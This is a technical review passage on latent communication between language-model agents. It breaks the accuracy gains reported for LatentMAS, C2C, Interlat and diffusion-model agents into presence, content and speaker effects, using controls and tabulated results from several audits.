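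Other systems use trained components. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of latent communication, describes Cache-to-Cache (C2C), in which a small trained network blends the speaker's cache into the listener's. Interlat, built by Du and colleagues, takes the hidden states a speaker produces while writing a plan and passes them through a trained adapter into the listener's input. KVComm copies the cache from only some of the speaker's layers.

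### Why higher accuracy is not enough

A message may improve a listener's accuracy because it contains useful information, gives the listener more stored computation to draw on, or provides a general cue about how to answer. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, by Jiaming Cheng, Subhransu Das and Rajiv Ramnath, Qwen3-8B scored 64.2% on the MedQA medical questions with no cache, 75.2% with the cache that LatentMAS normally delivers, and 74.8% with a cache from a different question. The speaker's work on the right question therefore accounts for only 0.4 of the 11.0 points gained, and the rest is a general benefit of receiving a cache.

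Much of the gain may have come from the listener giving answers in the required format. The marking program counted unreadable answers as wrong, and it couldn't read 554 of the listener's 2,500 answers without a cache, compared with 34 with the normal cache. Among the readable answers, the listener was right more often without the cache (82%) than with it (76%). This comparison is imperfect because the unreadable answers may have been to harder questions, but it gives little reason to think the cache improved the listener's medical reasoning.

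Replacing the cache with zeros lowered the listener's accuracy by 14.7 points in the same test, to 60.5%. This was 3.7 points below its score with no cache, so the zeros themselves caused about a quarter of the loss.

Some evaluations measure how well a perfect chooser would do by picking the better of two answers to each question, one given with a message and one without. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) shows that this potential gain is weak evidence of communication, because any change to the input can produce it. Moving each answer option by one place changed between 6.69% and 75.20% of a listener's answers. The researchers then built a control that changed as many answers as a real channel did, but took the new answers from irrelevant changes to the input. The control's potential gain was larger than C2C's in four of seven test groups, but smaller than that of text messages in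 all seven.

### Separating presence, content and speaker

Zhang and Emu split the effect of a latent message into parts by running the listener with no message, with the speaker's message about the current question, with the speaker's message about another question, and with a message the listener generated itself about the current question. The self-generated message uses as much computation as the speaker's and enters the listener in the same way.

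They compare the settings with five measures:

| Measure | What it compares | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and whether the speaker's own answer was correct | Whether the message encodes this fact about the speaker |
| Positive listening | The listener's predictions with the current message and with none | Whether the presence of a message matters |
| "Causal influence of communication" | The listener's predictions with the current message and with an other-episode message | Whether it matters which message arrives |
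| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the current message minus accuracy with an other-episode message | Whether content about this question improves answers |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the current message minus accuracy with a self-generated one | Whether a separate speaker improves answers |

Their "causal influence of communication" is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the listener's predictions in two message settings. This equals the mutual information that Lowe and colleagues' CIC formula would give if the speaker sent the two messages equally often. Lowe and colleagues' CIC instead uses the probability of each message in the current situation. A LatentMAS speaker samples no tokens, so it produces the same cache each time it reads the same question, and its CIC would be 0, as it is for any deterministic speaker. Using messages from other episodes avoids this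 problem.

Let U be the listener's accuracy in each setting. The overall effect of communicating then splits into two parts:

U_current − U_none = (U_other − U_none) + (U_current − U_other).

The first bracket is the effect that remains when the message is about another question, and the second is the effect of content about the current question. The equation always holds because U_other cancels. How informative the two parts are depends on which messages from other episodes are used, since a more harmful replacement increases the content effect without changing the overall effect.

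The table gives Zhang and Emu's results in percentage points. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and benchmark | Questions × runs | Overall effect | Effect of other-episode message | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
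| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

On GSM8K, a message about another problem lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, and content about the right problem recovered 5.17 of those points. The 95% intervals for both effects exclude zero. The model still scored slightly lower with the right message than with none, by only about 1 point, so the positive content effect doesn't mean that the message helped.

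On MATH-500, the smaller model solved nine more of the 60 problems, a gain of 15.00 points. More than half of this gain remained when the message was about a different problem. The 95% interval for the content effect runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, so the message's content could account for almost none of the gain or most of it.

Both parts changed sign on GSM8K when Zhang and Emu used the larger model. They report the reversal as a difference between point estimates, and it could easily be chance. With 60 questions run twice each, a content effect of −2.29 points is fewer than three answers out of 120. For the larger model on MATH-500, the content effect is less than one problem out of 40, and its interval includes zero.

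Giving the listener a message it generated itself tests whether it needed a separate speaker. On GSM8K, the smaller model did 2.00 points worse with the speaker's message than with its own, though the interval includes zero. The listener did better with content about the right problem than with content about the wrong one, but it could apparently produce the useful content alone.

On MATH-500, the larger model scored 10.00 points higher with the speaker's message than with its own, with an interval of 2.50 to 20.00. Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can add value even when the content effect is small. But the speaker's message was also 10.00 points better than no message, so the self-generated message had no overall effect on accuracy. A speaker's message about a different problem raised accuracy by 8.13 points, so the advantage can't have come mainly from the speaker's insight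 into the current problem. It may have come from something that all the speaker's messages shared, such as the instructions stored in its cache.

Zhang and Emu also found that changes in the listener's first token poorly predicted changes in accuracy. On MATH-500, messages improved accuracy even in some runs where they hardly affected the first token. Many solutions probably begin similarly, so measuring only the first token can miss effects that appear later in the answer.

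### Larger samples, smaller content effects

Cheng and colleagues tested the same system on 500 questions per benchmark, with five runs of each. They also ran the listener without a cache in five of these tests, so the same equation applies to their results. The last column repeats Zhang and Emu's content effects for comparison.

| Model and benchmark | Overall effect | Effect of other-episode cache | Effect of content | Content effect in Zhang and Emu |
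|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.60 | −3.12 | +1.52 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +0.64 | +0.64 | 0.00 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | −7.36 | −7.56 | +0.20 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | −0.04 | +0.32 | −0.36 | +1.56 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | +11.00 | +10.60 | +0.40 | Not tested |

In both audits, a message from another episode hurts the smaller model's performance on GSM8K, and the right content partly restores it, but this content effect is less than a third as large in the bigger sample. The larger model's content effect is zero, with a 90% interval of −0.98 to +0.98, so the reversal in Zhang and Emu's results was probably due to chance.

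The audits used different questions. Cheng and colleagues took their GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions from the benchmarks' training sets, so the listener could have memorised some answers and relied less on the messages. To check for this, they repeated the GSM8K test with the larger model on 500 official test questions. The content effect was −0.64 points, and its sign varied between runs.

A test that finds no significant effect may be too small to detect one. Cheng and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out any effect larger than 2.8 points in either direction. They chose this margin because Zou and colleagues had reported an average gain of 2.8% over agents that exchange text. The content effect was within this margin in all seven tests on Qwen3 models. In two tests on Mistral-Nemo-12B, they found no benefit from the right content but couldn't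 establish equivalence after correcting for multiple tests.

The margin is quite wide for this purpose. Zou and colleagues report gains over text of −1.6 to +2.3 points on the tasks in the seven Qwen3 tests, so a content effect could be as large as any of those gains and still count as negligible. With the 1-point margin that Zhang and Emu chose, only two of the seven tests would have passed. None of the intervals that Zhang and Emu display for their own content effects and self-substitution gaps fits within that margin.

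### Messages that the listener needs

A small content effect on ordinary benchmarks could mean that the listener doesn't need the message or that the channel can't carry the information. Cheng and colleagues distinguished these explanations with the test described earlier, in which only the speaker sees the pairs of invented names and words. They tested three channels with Qwen3-8B as the listener. The listener scored almost 100% when it received the pairs as text, compared with 25% for guessing.

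| Channel | Normal cache | Other-episode cache | Zeroed cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11.1% | 1.8% |
| KVComm | 31.6% | 22.6% | 24.3% |
| C2C | 23.0% | 22.7% | 6.0% |

LatentMAS delivered the facts perfectly, so its near-zero content effects on ordinary benchmarks don't mean its caches carry no information. KVComm delivered some information, although it copied only 11 of the model's 36 layers. C2C did no better with the right cache than with one about other pairs, and the difference changed sign from run to run. An auditor who compared C2C's normal cache only with zeros would have found a 17-point effect and might have mistaken it for communication.

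The C2C result covers one pair of models that isn't in the C2C paper's tables, so it doesn't contradict the gains reported there. C2C's developers trained its network on natural language, so the list of invented pairs might have been too unfamiliar. Cheng and colleagues put the invented pairs into short paragraphs and again detected no benefit from the right cache.

The LatentMAS cache also contains the speaker's prompt, where the pairs appear as text, so the method's success doesn't show that its latent thoughts carried the facts. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the most recent latent thoughts, accuracy fell to about 3.5%, whether the cache came from the right episode or another one. This is consistent with the listener having read the stored prompt, but only about 19% of its answers were readable, so the change had also disrupted the listener more generally.

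When they gave the listener the pairs as text alongside the cache, it answered all 500 questions correctly in every run, even with a cache from another episode. This is a better comparison than one between invented pairs and medical questions, because the task stays the same and only the listener's need for the message changes. However, because the scores were perfect, the test could not show any benefit from the right cache.

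Gazzaev and colleagues similarly made two diffusion language models depend on each other's messages. Only the first agent was told which of ten codes to report, and only the second was given the table of codes. The first agent therefore had to send a request, and the second had to read it and reply. The first agent gave the right code in 100.0% of 1,024 cases, compared with 9.8% without messages. When the researchers swapped an entry in the second agent's table, the first agent always reported the new code. When the agents could exchange messages only once, just before the answer, accuracy was 10.8%, because the second agent received the request too late to look anything up.

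### When wrong messages do harm

In QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, each answer depends on two facts. Gazzaev and colleagues gave one fact to each agent, along with four irrelevant statements, and let both see the question and options. These are the questions on which, as described earlier, the right message raised accuracy from 72.6% to 80.8% and a wrong one lowered it to 46.8%. In percentage points, the overall effect splits as

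8.2 = −25.8 + 34.0.

The content effect of 34.0 points includes the 25.8 points of harm from wrong messages. Over 1,000 questions, its 95% interval is 30.7 to 37.2, and the interval for the benefit over no message is 5.7 to 10.7. Gazzaev and colleagues reasonably take the content effect as evidence that the listener uses what the messages contain, but the effect doesn't measure how much communicating helps. A listener that could answer every question alone but copied any message it received would score 100% with no message, 100% with correct messages and 0% with wrong ones. Its content effect would be 100 points, even though communicating hadn't improved its score.

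The training method may explain why wrong messages did so much harm. When the researchers trained the part of the system that writes messages, they used a classifier to help preserve the label of the correct option in each message. A message may therefore work partly by indicating one of the eight options. Since every wrong message came from a question with a different correct label, a listener that relied on the indicated label would often choose the wrong option. A more neutral replacement would be a message from a speaker that had seen only the irrelevant statements, similar to the irrelevant pairs that Cheng and colleagues used.

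In the results above, the agents exchanged messages four times. When they worked separately and exchanged messages once at the end, the listener scored 87.8%, 7.0 points higher (interval 4.4 to 9.6). Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that repeated early messages interfere with each agent's work on its own evidence. The listener scored 15.2 points higher with the single exchange than with no message, but the researchers report no wrong-message control for the single exchange, so it isn't clear how much of this larger gain depends on the message's content.

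Messages can also disrupt a listener without misinforming it. Cheng and colleagues built a crude channel that inserted 16 vectors into the input of a model checking another model's answers to 200 questions. Without the vectors, the checker's changes produced a net gain of one correct answer. With the vectors, the changes produced a net loss of 36 correct answers when the vectors encoded the right message, and 46 when they came from another example or were random token embeddings. Most of the loss evidently came from inserting vectors at all, regardless of their content.

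### Training a listener to notice mismatched messages

Du and colleagues trained Interlat's listener to respond differently to messages from different tasks. One term in its training rewards a larger Jensen-Shannon divergence between the listener's predictions with the right message, H, and with a message from another task, H̃:

L_separation = −average JS( p(· | H), p(· | H̃) ).

This resembles the listening bias of Eccles and colleagues, but compares two real messages instead of a message and a blank. Both can reward useless reactions, so Du and colleagues add a term that keeps the listener's predictions close to those it would make after reading the speaker's plan as text.

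The table gives success rates on familiar tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household environment where agents act through text. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| What the listener receives | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LLaMA3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right message | 70.5% | 61.2% | 70.7% |
| No message | 62.1% | 50.5% | 63.6% |
| Message from another task | 61.4% | 53.6% | 65.0% |
| Randomly rotated message | 57.9% | 59.0% | 57.9% |
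| No message, in training or testing | 65.7% | 57.1% | 67.2% |

Listeners given messages from another task scored within about three points of their scores without messages. Most of the improvement from messages therefore depended on the message being about the right task. Du and colleagues had trained the listeners to tell such messages apart, so this result for Interlat may not hold for systems without that training.

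The rotated messages keep some simple statistical properties of the originals but lose their finer structure. Du and colleagues conclude that their listeners depended on that structure. This fits the results for the two larger models, which did worse with rotated messages than with none, but not for the smallest model, which kept 8.6 points of its 10.7-point gain with rotated messages.

The last row shows the success of models that Du and colleagues trained to act without messages or plans. These models did better than the Interlat listeners whose messages had been removed, probably because those listeners had come to rely on messages. Interlat's advantage is between 3.5 and 5 points over these models, compared with between 7 and 11 points over the listeners without messages.

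The separation term seems to have been necessary for the channel to work. When Du and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter listener without it, success fell to 58.8%. They report that the listener learned to ignore the messages and rely on its written instructions.

### Comparing the audits

Applying the same equation to all three systems shows how different two similar gains can be.

| Test | Overall effect | Effect of wrong message | Effect of content | Training of the channel |
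|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B, MedQA | +11.0 | +10.6 | +0.4 | None |
| LatentMAS, Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 | None |
| Interlat, Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | +8.3 | −0.7 | +9.0 | Supervised |
| Diffusion agents, QASC | +8.2 | −25.8 | +34.0 | Supervised |

The studies agree that a listener can use the content of a latent message. The evidence is strongest where the experimenters gave the speaker a fact the listener needed, then changed that fact or swapped the message. The studies also agree that higher accuracy with a message than without one doesn't show that the content was responsible. Their results differ most on the effect of a wrong message, which ranges from a gain of 10.6 points to a loss of 25.8. Reporting only the content effect would make QASC look like by far the most successful case of communication, although its overall gain is the smallest in the table.

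Supervised training may help a channel carry useful content, but it doesn't guarantee it. C2C also has a trained component, yet Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the speaker's private facts through it. The four tests also differ in their tasks, models and choice of wrong messages, so the table can't isolate the effect of training.

Interlat, C2C and the diffusion agents' channel were all trained on objectives that their designers wrote. LatentMAS uses the internal states of ordinary language models, and KVComm only selects which layers to copy. None of these channels is an emergent language like those that reinforcement-learning agents invent while pursuing a reward. Gazzaev and colleagues make this point about their own system, and they detected no benefit when they tried a trained channel on a different kind of task without retraining it. Positive listening in these systems shows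 that a listener can use another model's internal states, but not that the two models developed their own code.
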